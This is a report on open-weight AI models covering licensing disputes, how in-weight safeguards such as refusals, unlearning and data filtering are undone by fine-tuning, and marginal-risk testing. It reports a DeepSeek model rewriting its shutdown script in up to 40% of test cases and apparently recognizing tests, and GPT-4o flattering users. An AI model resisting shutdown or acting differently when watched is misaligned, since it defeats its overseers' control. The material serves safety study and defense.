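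American companies have moved in the opposite direction. Brand and Lambert report that Google and Meta have switched to Apache 2.0 for their open models. Users have to check the license of the exact model they download, since neither the developer's name nor its country is a reliable guide. A stricter license on a new version doesn't normally change the terms of an old one, so people who have a copy of GLM-5.2 can keep using it under the MIT license.

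### What counts as open source

The label "open source" can have legal consequences, because the EU's AI Act exempts some open-source models from part of its rules. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, published in October 2024, requires that anyone be free to use the system for any purpose, study it, change it and share it without asking permission. The developer must also supply the weights, the code and a description of the training data.

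The Open Source AI Definition requires a description of the training data detailed enough for others to build a comparable system. The description must cover where the data came from and how the developer selected, labeled and filtered it, and list where others can get any data that is public or for sale. The developer doesn't have to publish the data itself. Meta describes the data for Llama 4 Scout as about 40 trillion tokens of public data, licensed data and information from its own products. Nobody could rebuild the model from that description, so Llama 4 would fail the definition even if its license had no user cap.

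Some free-software advocates consider the definition too weak. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports such software, argued in 2024 that the definition erodes the meaning of open source. These critics see training data as a model's closest equivalent to source code, and a description of the data as a poor substitute because nobody can train on it. The initiative answers that developers often can't legally publish data such as medical records, and that rules on copyrighted text differ between countries. It says that requiring publication would exclude many useful systems whose developers share everything they lawfully can.

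Others find the definition too strict. Meta rejected it, saying there is no single definition of open-source AI. In *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI*, Frank argues that most users don't need to reproduce a model to deploy, audit or customize it, and that most customers treat "open weights" and "open source" as the same thing. He also writes that the initiative requires public training data, which overstates the rule. Frank is right about an insurer that only wants to fine-tune a model, but an auditor who wants to know why a model has a political slant, or whether someone planted a backdoor, would find out much more with a record of its training.

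The Linux Foundation offers a graded alternative called the Model Openness Framework. It lists the components of a release, such as the weights, code, data and documentation, and calls for an open license suited to each. The lowest class, Open Model, requires the architecture, the final weights and basic documentation. Open Tooling adds the code for training, testing and running the model, and Open Science adds the training data and a research paper, among other things.

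Tse and colleagues say both approaches treat openness as a spectrum. That describes the framework better, since a system either meets the initiative's definition or doesn't. Under the framework, a developer that publishes only weights under Apache 2.0 gets some credit, and a buyer can see what is missing. A license like Llama's still doesn't count as open. The OSAI Index is a third scheme. Its *Llama 4* page rates that model component by component and checks whether approved open-source licenses cover the whole project, including its data.

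### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

In March 2026, the coding-tool company Cursor appeared to ignore an attribution clause when it launched a model called Composer 2. It described the model's training in detail but didn't name the model it had started from. According to *中国大模型的集体隐形出海* (王, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the use of Chinese models abroad, a developer found an identifier beginning with "kimi-k2p5" in Cursor's API traffic within a day. Employees of Moonshot, Kimi's developer, then wrote that the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, was identical to Kimi's and that nobody had asked for permission.

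Kimi K2.5, the base model, came with the MIT license plus one clause, which a reader quoted at the time of release in the online discussion *Kimi Released Kimi K2.5, Open-Source Visual SOTA-Agentic Model*. Commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue had to "prominently display" the name Kimi K2.5 on their user interface, even if they used a derivative of the model. 王 puts Cursor's revenue at about $167 million a month, eight times the revenue threshold.

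Cursor confirmed the model's origin. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Lee Robinson, a vice president, said only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from the base. This may show that Cursor did more than rename Kimi, but it doesn't resolve the license complaint, because the clause makes no exception for derivatives with a lot of additional training. According to 王, Cursor's founder called the missing credit a mistake.

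Moonshot then ended the dispute with a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced on March 20. Moonshot congratulated Cursor, said it was proud to have provided the foundation, and explained that Cursor used the model through Fireworks, a hosting company, "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". Two months later, Cursor named the base model in the first sentence of its announcement of Composer 2.5.

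The two companies settled the matter without a public ruling on the license. Cursor may never have owed the credit if the Fireworks agreement replaced the public terms; otherwise, Moonshot chose not to insist on it. The Kimi K3 license would avoid this question because it exempts anyone who uses the model through a "certified inference partner" from both the display rule and the need for a separate agreement.

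Publicity worked faster than a lawsuit could have. 王 describes a similar case from two days earlier, when the Japanese company Rakuten released a model without the license file of its base, DeepSeek-V3. Users identified the base within 12 hours, and Rakuten added the file. Both companies had a reputation to protect and had left clues that outsiders could find.

### Whether a court would enforce a license

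Copyright would give a developer the strongest claim in court, because it applies to anyone who copies the model, whether or not they agreed to the license. A US appeals court held in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) that someone who violates the conditions of an open-source software license can be liable for copyright infringement.

American copyright protects original expression by a human author, but a program sets a model's weights during training. Developers can reply that people choose the data, the architecture and the training settings, and that copyright covers compiled programs even though no programmer writes the individual bytes. The comparison with compiled programs is weak in one respect, because a compiler translates what a programmer wrote, whereas most of the text that shapes a language model belongs to other people.

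Whether anyone owns a copyright in model weights may also depend on the country, since Britain's 1988 copyright law includes a rule for some works that have no human author. The question appears to be untested in court. Meta sent copyright takedown requests after LLaMA leaked in 2023, but these led to no ruling on it. Ordinary copyright does cover the code and documentation that come with a model, although users can often replace those with their own.

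Without copyright protection, a developer has to rely on contract, which binds only people who agreed to it. Meta has better evidence of agreement than Moonshot, because Meta's download page asks for a full legal name and has a button marked "I Accept", while Moonshot's license for Kimi K3 is a text file next to the weights. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), a US appeals court refused to enforce software terms against people who could have downloaded the program without seeing them. A student might successfully argue that they hadn't noticed Moonshot's license, but a large cloud company that had negotiated with Moonshot would struggle to do so.

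Whether a license rests on copyright or only on contract matters most when someone redistributes a model. Suppose a developer accepts Meta's terms, fine-tunes Llama and posts the result with an Apache 2.0 label, and a company then downloads that version in good faith. If copyright protects the weights, the company is infringing, because the developer couldn't give away rights that belonged to Meta. If it doesn't, Meta can sue the developer for breach of contract but may have no claim against the company. Meta tries to close this gap with an agreement that binds anyone who uses any part of Llama, but a court might not accept that people agreed to terms they had never seen.

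Contract damages also depend on a loss that the developer can prove. A host that should have paid Moonshot a share of its revenue has caused a measurable loss. The loss from a missing "Built with Llama" label is much harder to prove, and when someone uses a model for fraud, the victims bear most of the loss. Payment terms should therefore be easier to enforce through contract than attribution requirements or bans on certain uses.

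A developer has to discover a breach before it can sue. If someone publishes a derivative, the developer can compare its weights with the original's, because fine-tuning usually leaves them very similar. A hosted product reveals less to outsiders. Cursor left the base model's name in its traffic, but if a more careful company removed it, outsiders would have to rely on the tokenizer or on patterns in the model's answers. Thomson Reuters announced only that its new model had a strong open-source foundation, and its technology chief named Alibaba's Qwen3.5 when an interviewer asked, 王 reports. A developer would rarely learn of a breach inside a private company unless an employee or a lawsuit revealed it.

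### How licenses get lost

Many derivatives on Hugging Face have the wrong license label or none. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced licenses across 364,000 datasets, 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of the cases where an application used a model, the application had a permissive license that omitted the model's restrictions.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) studied about 2 million models, counted 162 license types, and compared derivatives with the models they came from. When the license changed, it tended to move from restrictive commercial terms toward permissive or copyleft ones. (Copyleft licenses require derivatives to stay under the same open terms.) For example, derivatives of Google's Gemma were often labeled MIT or Apache 2.0. Gemma's license at the time banned certain uses, while MIT and Apache 2.0 ban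 none, and a fine-tuner can't remove Google's conditions by choosing a different label.

Much of the loss of license information occurs in the first generation of derivatives. *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (2026) followed 880,057 models through up to four generations. Half of the direct derivatives of Gemma models had no license label, as did half of the direct derivatives of models whose license fell under "other". Across all the models, 55.46% had at least one compliance risk or conflicting label.

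That figure doesn't mean that more than half of these models are unlawful. A missing label may be an oversight by someone who follows every condition, and conflicting labels don't prove that anyone has used the model in a forbidden way. A Llama derivative with an MIT label is a more serious problem, because people who rely on the label may ignore Meta's terms. The studies also count every model equally, although many derivatives have hardly any users.

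Large companies are careless as well. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 462 models and datasets with permissive labels from 15 major organizations on Hugging Face. Only seven, or 1.5%, included both the license text and a copyright notice. None of Google's 116 or Meta's 133 did, compared with three of the Allen Institute for AI's 79. An owner doesn't breach its own license by leaving out the notice, but people who want to pass the model on correctly have no notice to copy.

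A company that plans to build on a derivative model should trace it back to the original and save the license of each version along the way. Software can do part of this. Jewitt and colleagues built a prototype that encodes almost 200 license clauses and could resolve 86.4% of the conflicts they found in applications.

### Whom use bans reach

License bans on particular uses affect law-abiding companies more than people who intend harm. MiniMax forbids any military use of M2.7 and M3. A defense contractor with a legal department will choose another model, but a militia that runs one of these models on its own server has no reason to comply. A fraudster who already risks prison won't be deterred by liability for breach of contract, and MiniMax would probably never find out. Vague bans can also deter harmless users. Llama's policy forbids presenting the model's output as human-written, which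 could worry a novelist or a company that sends automated letters without a label.

The main argument for use bans is that many people get their models through companies that do follow licenses. Nvidia, for example, hosts a trial of MiniMax M3 and describes it as "ready for non-commercial use", which is stricter than M3's own terms. A host can write a developer's bans into its customer contracts and close the accounts of customers who break them. It can also see far more of what those customers do than the developer can. A clear ban also helps an employee who objects to a project, and it gives a site like Hugging Face a reason to remove a derivative made for a forbidden purpose.

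Enforcing a license through hosting companies works best for the largest models. Few people can run Kimi K3 on their own hardware, so someone who wanted to misuse it would usually need a host, which would risk its business by allowing the misuse. A small model can run on a laptop, where its user can ignore the license without being noticed. For small models, a license does little to prevent deliberate misuse, so any protection has to come from safeguards built into the weights or from defenses outside the model.

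## Which safeguards survive once weights are public

A company that hosts a model can check who opens an account, screen each prompt before the model receives it and each answer before the user sees it, and search its logs for signs of abuse. These server-side safeguards are separate programs that stay on the company's servers when it publishes the weights. A download includes only the in-weight safeguards, which are the effects of training on what the model knows and how it responds.

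Some developers also publish a filter that others can run alongside the model, as Alibaba did with Qwen3Guard. A school or bank may want one, but a user who doesn't can leave it out. The filter therefore mostly prevents accidents and stops people who wouldn't try to get around it.

### One model with and without guardrails

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) gives an idea of how much protection depends on guardrails outside the weights. DeepSeek paid for the evaluation, but Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek could not change or veto the findings. Concordia AI tested the model through an API, with and without additional guardrails.

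In one test of whether the model would interfere with a script meant to shut it down, it rewrote the script in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. Someone who downloads the weights and adds no guardrails of their own should expect a rate closer to 40%.

Neither percentage is a good forecast of how the model would behave in real work, because Concordia AI often saw signs that it recognized the benchmark as a test, and a model may act differently when it knows it is being tested. The results on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, don't depend on that benchmark. When the testers adapted their jailbreaks to the model's responses, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the type of harm. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points and helped most with biological risks. DeepSeek now approves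 hosted service and weight release separately, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

### Refusals

People who have the weights can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals. Tse and colleagues point out that only one person has to do this, because everyone else can download the modified copy. They also cite evidence that the difference in dangerous capability between an intact model and one with its refusals removed grows with model size.

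Harmless fine-tuning, like the law firm's training on its contracts, can also weaken refusals by accident, because nothing in the new training preserves them. It can weaken some stronger defenses too. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned protected models on ordinary Wikipedia text and found that circuit breaking, a defense against giving out biological knowledge, quickly stopped working.

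### Unlearning

A refusal leaves the model's knowledge in place. Unlearning is an attempt to take the knowledge out of a finished model. A common method, RMU, works on the activations in one of the model's layers. It adjusts the weights to reduce this quantity:

‖*h*(dangerous text) − *c**u*‖² + *α*‖*h*(ordinary text) − *h*₀(ordinary text)‖²

Here *h* is the model's activations during unlearning, and *h*₀ is the original model's activations. The direction *u* is random, and *c* and *α* are numbers the developer chooses. The first term pushes the activations for dangerous text toward a meaningless value. The second term keeps the activations for ordinary text where they were, so the model stays useful. Circuit breaking is similar, but it pushes the activations for dangerous text to be at right angles to their original values.

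Unlearning works well when people only ask the model questions. In tests by O'Brien and colleagues, circuit breaking suppressed biological knowledge about as well as leaving the material out of training, but it did much worse once the researchers changed the weights. Tse and colleagues cite a study in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading unlearning methods.

The likely reason is that unlearning changes how the model retrieves a fact but leaves most of the stored fact intact. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier research that describes such a change as a thin "wrapper" over the model's abilities. A little further training can undo a change this small, even if the new examples contain none of the dangerous facts.

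### Tamper-resistant training

Tamper-resistant training prepares a model for the attack. The developer makes a temporary copy of the model and fine-tunes it on dangerous material, as an attacker would. The developer then measures how much of the dangerous ability came back and adjusts the original model so that the same attack would recover less. Repeating this many times with different attacks amounts to minimizing

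*L*(ordinary text; *θ*) − *λ* × average of *L*(dangerous text; *θ* after an attack)

where *θ* is the model's weights and *L* is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. The number *λ* sets how much ordinary performance the developer will give up for resistance.

Each adjustment requires a simulated attack, so developers can in practice simulate only short ones. A real attacker can train for longer or choose settings that the developer never tried. O'Brien and colleagues report that attackers could consistently undo the existing methods in several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer. A step is one adjustment of the weights, based on a small batch of text. The team left TAR, the best-known method, out of its comparison because it was delicate and required a lot of computation, and because earlier tests had found that it damaged unrelated abilities.

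They did test a related method that takes less compute, latent adversarial training. It disturbs the model's activations to bring out the unwanted behavior and trains the model to behave well anyway. Adding it to circuit breaking helped against some prompt-based attacks, but the combination still failed after fine-tuning on Wikipedia.

### Filtering the training data

A developer can also keep dangerous material out of the training data, so the model never learns it. It is hard to find this material among hundreds of millions of documents without also discarding most of the ones about biology.

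O'Brien and colleagues, mainly from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, filtered the training data in two stages. They had a language model extract key terms from about 24,000 papers on sensitive biology. A simple program then searched every training document for those terms and kept the roughly 91% that contained fewer than two. A small classifier, trained partly on expert-labeled examples, estimated how likely each remaining document was to contain sensitive material. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

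The researchers then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. For the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and dropped every document the word search had flagged, which was 8.4% of the main training set. The filtered models did no worse on general tests, but they scored no better than chance on questions about sensitive biology asked without a list of possible answers.

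To attack the models, the researchers fine-tuned them on 305 million tokens from the same kind of papers they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best defenses added after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia had no effect on their knowledge of sensitive biology.

Filtering the training data lasts longer than unlearning because a filtered model doesn't contain the facts. An attacker must find text that contains them and train the model on it. Unlearning leaves the facts in the weights, so the attacker only has to make them accessible again.

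#### Later experiments

Later studies have made filtering more precise. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A biology article with two sentences about treating patients would lose those sentences and keep the rest.

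The largest model trained with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. When whole documents were filtered instead, the equivalent was about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects. Despite its lack of medical knowledge, it learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did.

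Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used some of the removed documents to make the model worse at predicting medical text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step on these documents that adjusted the weights in the opposite direction. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers an attacker had to train the model on before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

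| Defense | Tokens needed, 113 million parameters | Tokens needed, 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 130,000 | 100,000 |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning with RMU | 170,000 | 150,000 |
| Filtering tokens | 160,000 | 230,000 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 390,000 | 2,090,000 |

Suppression made the larger model about 20 times as hard to retrain as filtering alone did, and the advantage grew with model size. But two million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's training data. When the researchers continued the attack to 0.08%, the suppressed model answered medical questions at least as well as the one with token filtering.

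The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood far more training than the 100,000 tokens in this table, probably because the two studies measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, which takes few examples, but it has to learn the facts to answer questions.

The most discouraging result comes from protein language models, which developers usually publish with open weights. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 3 billion parameters on data that excluded viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but barely changed their results on other proteins, and the effect grew with model size. However, fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the lost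 performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one data-center chip and cost $47 to $79.

Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. A standard rule of thumb gives a similar figure. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so training 6.9 billion parameters on 305 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. At the efficiency that Maiwald and colleagues assume, one H100 chip would need about ten hours, which would cost about $40 at $4 an hour.

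#### What filtering depends on

Because computing is cheap, the protection depends on how hard it is to get suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues note that the dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make, and they expect truly dangerous material to be harder to put together. Maiwald and colleagues accept that an attacker may lack the data or the skill. However, developers mostly filter text from the public web, and a capable attacker could look for the same text there. As a precaution, O'Brien and colleagues did not publish the documents they removed.

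Filtering also works better for some kinds of harm than others. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that it can durably remove a model's knowledge of whole fields of science or engineering, but not toxic language or a willingness to help with harmful requests. Toxic language doesn't depend on rare knowledge. It is also unclear whether filtering can separate attack from defense in cybersecurity, since both rely on much of the same knowledge.

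How well filtering works also depends on the details of the filter. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic experiment that removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. This lowered accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%, measured relative to random guessing, so the model kept much of the ability. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which filtering was ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss. Developers rarely say how much they filtered or how, so outsiders can't easily tell why one attempt worked and another didn't.

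### When the missing facts arrive at run time

A model trained on filtered data can still use facts that were missing from its training data if a user pastes a paper into the prompt or a search tool fetches one. Filtering doesn't remove the general ability to understand a scientific text, which the developer wants to keep.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers. The filtered models did badly when given only the questions, but did well, much like the unfiltered model, when also given the summary containing the answer. Circuit breaking limited performance even with the summary, because it interferes with how a model handles the subject, wherever the facts come from.

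Filtering and circuit breaking together did best across most of the attacks, but no model withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the text.

How much this matters depends on what the model adds. O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a search tool can find the dangerous information, a person could use the same tool without the model. That argument is fair for a single fact on a single page, but less reassuring when the work requires combining many papers or fixing a failed experiment, because a strong model could help with both. A developer that publishes a filtered model should therefore test it with access to search and documents, since its users will have them.

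### Modular training

Filtering makes the model less useful to people with good reasons to ask, such as vaccine researchers. A developer could train one model with virology and one without, but each extra version would need another expensive training run. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get several versions from one run. The work was done mainly at the company AE Studio, together with Anthropic.

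Their method, GRAM, adds small modules to each layer of the model, one for every sensitive subject. The output of a layer is

*h*out = *E*₁(*h*in) + *m*₂*E*₂(*h*in) + … + *m*ₙ*E*ₙ(*h*in)

where *E*₁ is the core that every text uses and the other *E*s are the modules. Each *m* is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. When the model trains on virology papers, the core and the virology module both help to predict the next token. The training program always updates the virology module afterward, but it updates the core only some of the time, half the time in the main experiment. Most of the specialized knowledge therefore ends up in the module. On ordinary text, the program always updates the core and sometimes switches on a random module, so that the core works with or without it.

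After training, the developer can delete the virology module. An open release could contain only the core, while approved laboratories use the full model on the developer's servers.

Roland and colleagues first tried this on children's stories, with a separate module for each of four topics. They scored each model by the fraction of a normal training run that would give the same result. With a topic's module on, GRAM scored 0.99 on alien stories. On one of the topics it was meant to forget, it scored 0.61, compared with 0.65 for a model trained on filtered stories. The last two scores are well above zero, presumably because a model can predict much of any children's story from other children's stories.

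They then trained a model with 800 million parameters on general text plus virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialized code. Deleting a module removed knowledge of its subject nearly as well as filtering had. Fine-tuning on the deleted subject restored little of that knowledge, whereas a model treated with an unlearning method recovered almost completely. The same pattern appeared in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

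GRAM did better than filtering when half the training data had its labels removed. A filter lets unlabeled virology through as ordinary text, and the whole model learns from it. GRAM keeps all its modules on for unlabeled text, so the virology module can still absorb much of the virology content. This advantage could be valuable because real training data always contains dangerous documents that nobody has labeled.

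The method is still some way from practical use. Roland and colleagues say that Anthropic has not applied it to its production models and that they don't yet know how best to turn a GRAM model into an assistant that follows instructions. Larger models fall further behind an unfiltered model of the same size on the deleted subject, but they still know more about it than smaller models do. Modular training also can't stop a user from supplying the missing text. In an online discussion of the research, a reader asked whether future models might work out the missing knowledge themselves. One reply was that this would at least take more computing than already having it.

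### How to test durability

Developers usually test a model's safety by sending it prompts and grading the answers. This can reveal a dangerous ability but can't show that a model lacks one, because someone with the weights can do much more than write prompts. Tse and colleagues want developers to attack their own models before release using the full range of changes users can make, including fine-tuning, editing weights, changing activations, quantizing the model and merging it with another.

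The result of such a test depends heavily on how hard the testers try.

| Study | Largest model attacked | Longest fine-tuning attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roland and colleagues | 5 billion parameters | About 0.5 million tokens | Little of the deleted subject came back |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | About 16 million tokens | Even the strongest defense matched an unfiltered model after 2.1 million |
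| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | 305 million tokens | Filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | About 1.3 billion tokens | Nearly all of the lost performance came back |

The studies used different subjects and measures, so the table can't be used to rank the defenses, and its first row doesn't show that modular training lasts longest. Roland and colleagues say their test represents an attacker with limited means, and that more data or computing power should partly restore even a filtered model.

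Earlier work overstated the durability of safeguards partly because it tested them against short fine-tuning attacks. Many studies stopped after a few hundred steps, although someone who can run 100 steps can usually run 10,000. Testers also tend to try only one set of attack settings. Tse and colleagues cite a study by Xiangyu Qi and others which found that evaluations can easily make safeguards look more durable than they are. Even shuffling the attacker's examples differently could defeat a defense that had seemed strong.

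The test questions can mislead too. WMDP-Bio, a widely used multiple-choice test of sensitive biology, has four options per question, so random guessing should score 25%. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. A model can therefore appear to have knowledge of biology that it lacks, and fine-tuning may raise its score by improving its guessing rather than by adding knowledge. To address this, the team removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version of the test that never presents the options together.

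A good test gives the attacker a realistic budget and lets the testers look for the best settings, as Glarou and Jaggi did when they chose the learning rate and schedule that broke each model fastest. It repeats the attack with different random seeds and includes harmless fine-tuning and combined attacks, since those have defeated defenses that survived simpler attacks. The most useful result is an estimate of what an attack requires, such as "$80 and a set of viral proteins", which a developer can compare with the resources of the people it worries about. Even a careful test gives only an upper limit on those requirements, because somebody may find an easier attack later. Measuring how much harm a model could do without its safeguards requires separate tests of its worst-case capabilities.

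### Tracing copies and their output

Watermarks are meant to show which model produced a text, and fingerprints are meant to show which model a product is built on. This information would help if safeguards can't prevent misuse.

A typical text watermark works while the model is writing. Before each token, a program uses a secret key and the preceding text to pick half of the vocabulary, and makes the tokens in that half slightly more likely. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count how many tokens come from the chosen halves. Ordinary text of *T* tokens contains about *T*/2 of them, with a standard deviation of √*T*/2. For 200 tokens, that is 100, with a standard deviation of about 7. A count of 140 would be nearly six standard deviations above the average, which happens by chance in about one in a hundred million texts.

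The provider of a hosted model can run the watermarking program on every answer, but someone who runs the model locally can leave it out. Researchers have therefore tried training the watermark into the weights, so that the model favors certain tokens without a separate program. Fine-tuning or editing the weights can weaken or remove this watermark.

A fingerprint identifies the model instead of its output. The developer might train in a harmless backdoor, so that the model gives an odd, fixed answer to a secret phrase. The developer can then send the phrase to a hosted product and see whether the answer comes back. Such a test could have shown what Cursor's Composer 2 was built on even if the company had hidden the name "Kimi". When a derivative is public, comparing its weights with the original's also works, and some researchers have proposed a searchable map of all public models and their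 descendants.

Tse and colleagues say that watermarks and fingerprints make anonymous misuse harder, though people can defeat both with some effort. Both work best against companies that are careless or don't know about them. A fingerprint identifies only the model, which thousands of people may have.

### Why fixes don't reach old copies

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and people outside the company found that the new version flattered users excessively and sometimes encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version, and ChatGPT's users didn't have to do anything. Casper and colleagues contrast this with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which was downloaded more than 3 million times a month. If someone found a similar flaw in it, OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but it couldn't replace the copies people already had.

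Even users who want the correction may get it late. A company that has fine-tuned the old version has to fine-tune the new one and test it again, and an adapter made for the old weights may not work well with the new ones. If the maker of a popular derivative has lost interest, everyone who relies on it keeps the flaw. Hosts and download sites can speed adoption by switching to the corrected version and putting a warning on the old one.

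None of this affects people who prefer the old version because of its flaw. A developer could keep some control by encrypting the weights so that they run only on hardware with an approved key, but nobody has shown that this works for the largest models. It would also let the developer switch the model off, which many users of open weights are trying to avoid.

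## How much risk an open release adds

Criminals can use a new model to do harm they would have done anyway with older tools. A developer deciding whether to publish a model therefore needs to know its marginal risk, the harm the release makes possible beyond what existing models and tools allow. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) credits the concept to a 2024 paper by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, and many risk analyses now use it.

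### Marginal risk as a calculation

The estimate starts with a particular threat, such as break-ins to company networks, and a particular kind of attacker. The analyst then asks how often these attackers succeed with the tools they have, how much more often they would succeed with the new model, and how much harm defenders could prevent with the same model. For one year:

added harm = *N* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *H* − *B*

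Here *N* is the number of attackers, *p*₀ is each attacker's chance of success without the release, and *p*₁ is that chance with the release. *H* is the harm from one success, and *B* is the harm that defenders prevent only because they have the model.

Suppose 2,000 criminal groups try to break into companies each year, 5% succeed, and each break-in costs the victim $3 million. If a new open-weight model raises the success rate to 6%, break-ins rise from 100 to 120, and the extra 20 cost $60 million. If companies also use the model to find their own weak points and prevent 12 break-ins that way, the release adds 8 break-ins and $24 million in costs. The original 100 don't count as added risk because they would have happened without the release, even if every attacker used the new model.

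The risk an open release adds depends heavily on the attacker. A model that explains standard laboratory methods may help a novice a lot but a trained virologist hardly at all. Zhang finds that developers often leave their assumptions about attackers unstated, and proposes describing each type of attacker by technical skill, subject knowledge, organization, infrastructure, money and time.

In practice, nobody can fill in all the terms. Tests of a model's abilities help estimate *p*₁ but give little information about how many people would try an attack, and *B* depends on what thousands of companies do with the model after its release.

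### When small risks add up

Critics object that small increases in risk can add up over a series of releases. In the example, ten releases that each add one point to the success rate would raise the rate from 5% to 15%. Each developer could truthfully report $60 million a year of extra harm before defenses, but the series would add $600 million. Measurement error makes the increase easier to miss. A score of 30% on a test with 40 pass-or-fail tasks has a margin of error of about 14 points, so several developers in a row could find no significant increase over the previous open model while the models kept getting more capable.

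Each release also raises the baseline for the next one. Once a company has published a model that helps with hacking, its rivals can publish equally capable ones and correctly report that they add almost no risk, so the least cautious developer sets the standard for everybody. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued similarly about closed models in June, writing that limiting access to Anthropic's Mythos made less difference now that open-weight models had come so close to matching it.

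The calculation still holds despite these objections, because withholding a model protects nobody if attackers can already download an equally good one. But the objections do show that developers need to compare a model both with the best open one available today, to see what its own release would change, and with the models of a fixed earlier date, to see what all the releases since then have changed together.

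The calculation should also include what would happen without the release. If another company will publish an equally capable model in three months, the release in the example adds a total of $15 million of harm before defenses, instead of $60 million every year. This reasoning is easy to abuse, because two developers that each expect the other to publish can both use it to justify publishing first.

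### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous a determined attacker could make it. Its researchers trained away the model's refusals, then fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating a biological threat and let it search the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking exercises. They also used methods that improve results without further training, such as having the model answer a question many times and taking the most common answer.

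OpenAI compared the fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with its closed model o3. The fine-tuned versions scored below o3 overall, and o3 was itself below the "High" capability level in OpenAI's safety policy. On biology benchmarks, the fine-tuned gpt-oss matched the best open-weight models within the margin of error or scored slightly better. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss.

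Only the comparison with other open-weight models measures marginal risk. People who wanted to misuse o3 had to get past OpenAI's filters and could lose their accounts, so they could not use its full abilities as freely as they could use those of an open-weight model like Kimi K2. The comparison with o3 instead shows that gpt-oss stayed below OpenAI's own danger level.

An open release can also add little risk when the risk from existing models is already worrying. Zhang notes that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 points below o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. The best models on that test, some of them open-weight, came within five points of the score OpenAI estimated for human experts.

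### Hacking tests of stronger open models

Government institutes have since tested much stronger open-weight models, mainly for hacking ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, compared open and closed models on 70 short tasks and on simulated computer networks. One network, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did as well as closed models released four months earlier, and on The Last Ones it matched one released just under seven months earlier. In AISI's unpublished tests of open models from 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months.

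AISI treats the lag as time to prepare. Defenders who can use the best closed models have those months to find and fix flaws before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards.

Days before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, the UK's AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the model together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it well below the leading closed models. In one test, ExploitBench, a model has to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The most serious result is the ability to run any code on the target. Kimi K3 never achieved it, while the leading closed models did for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In another test, The Last Ones, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models.

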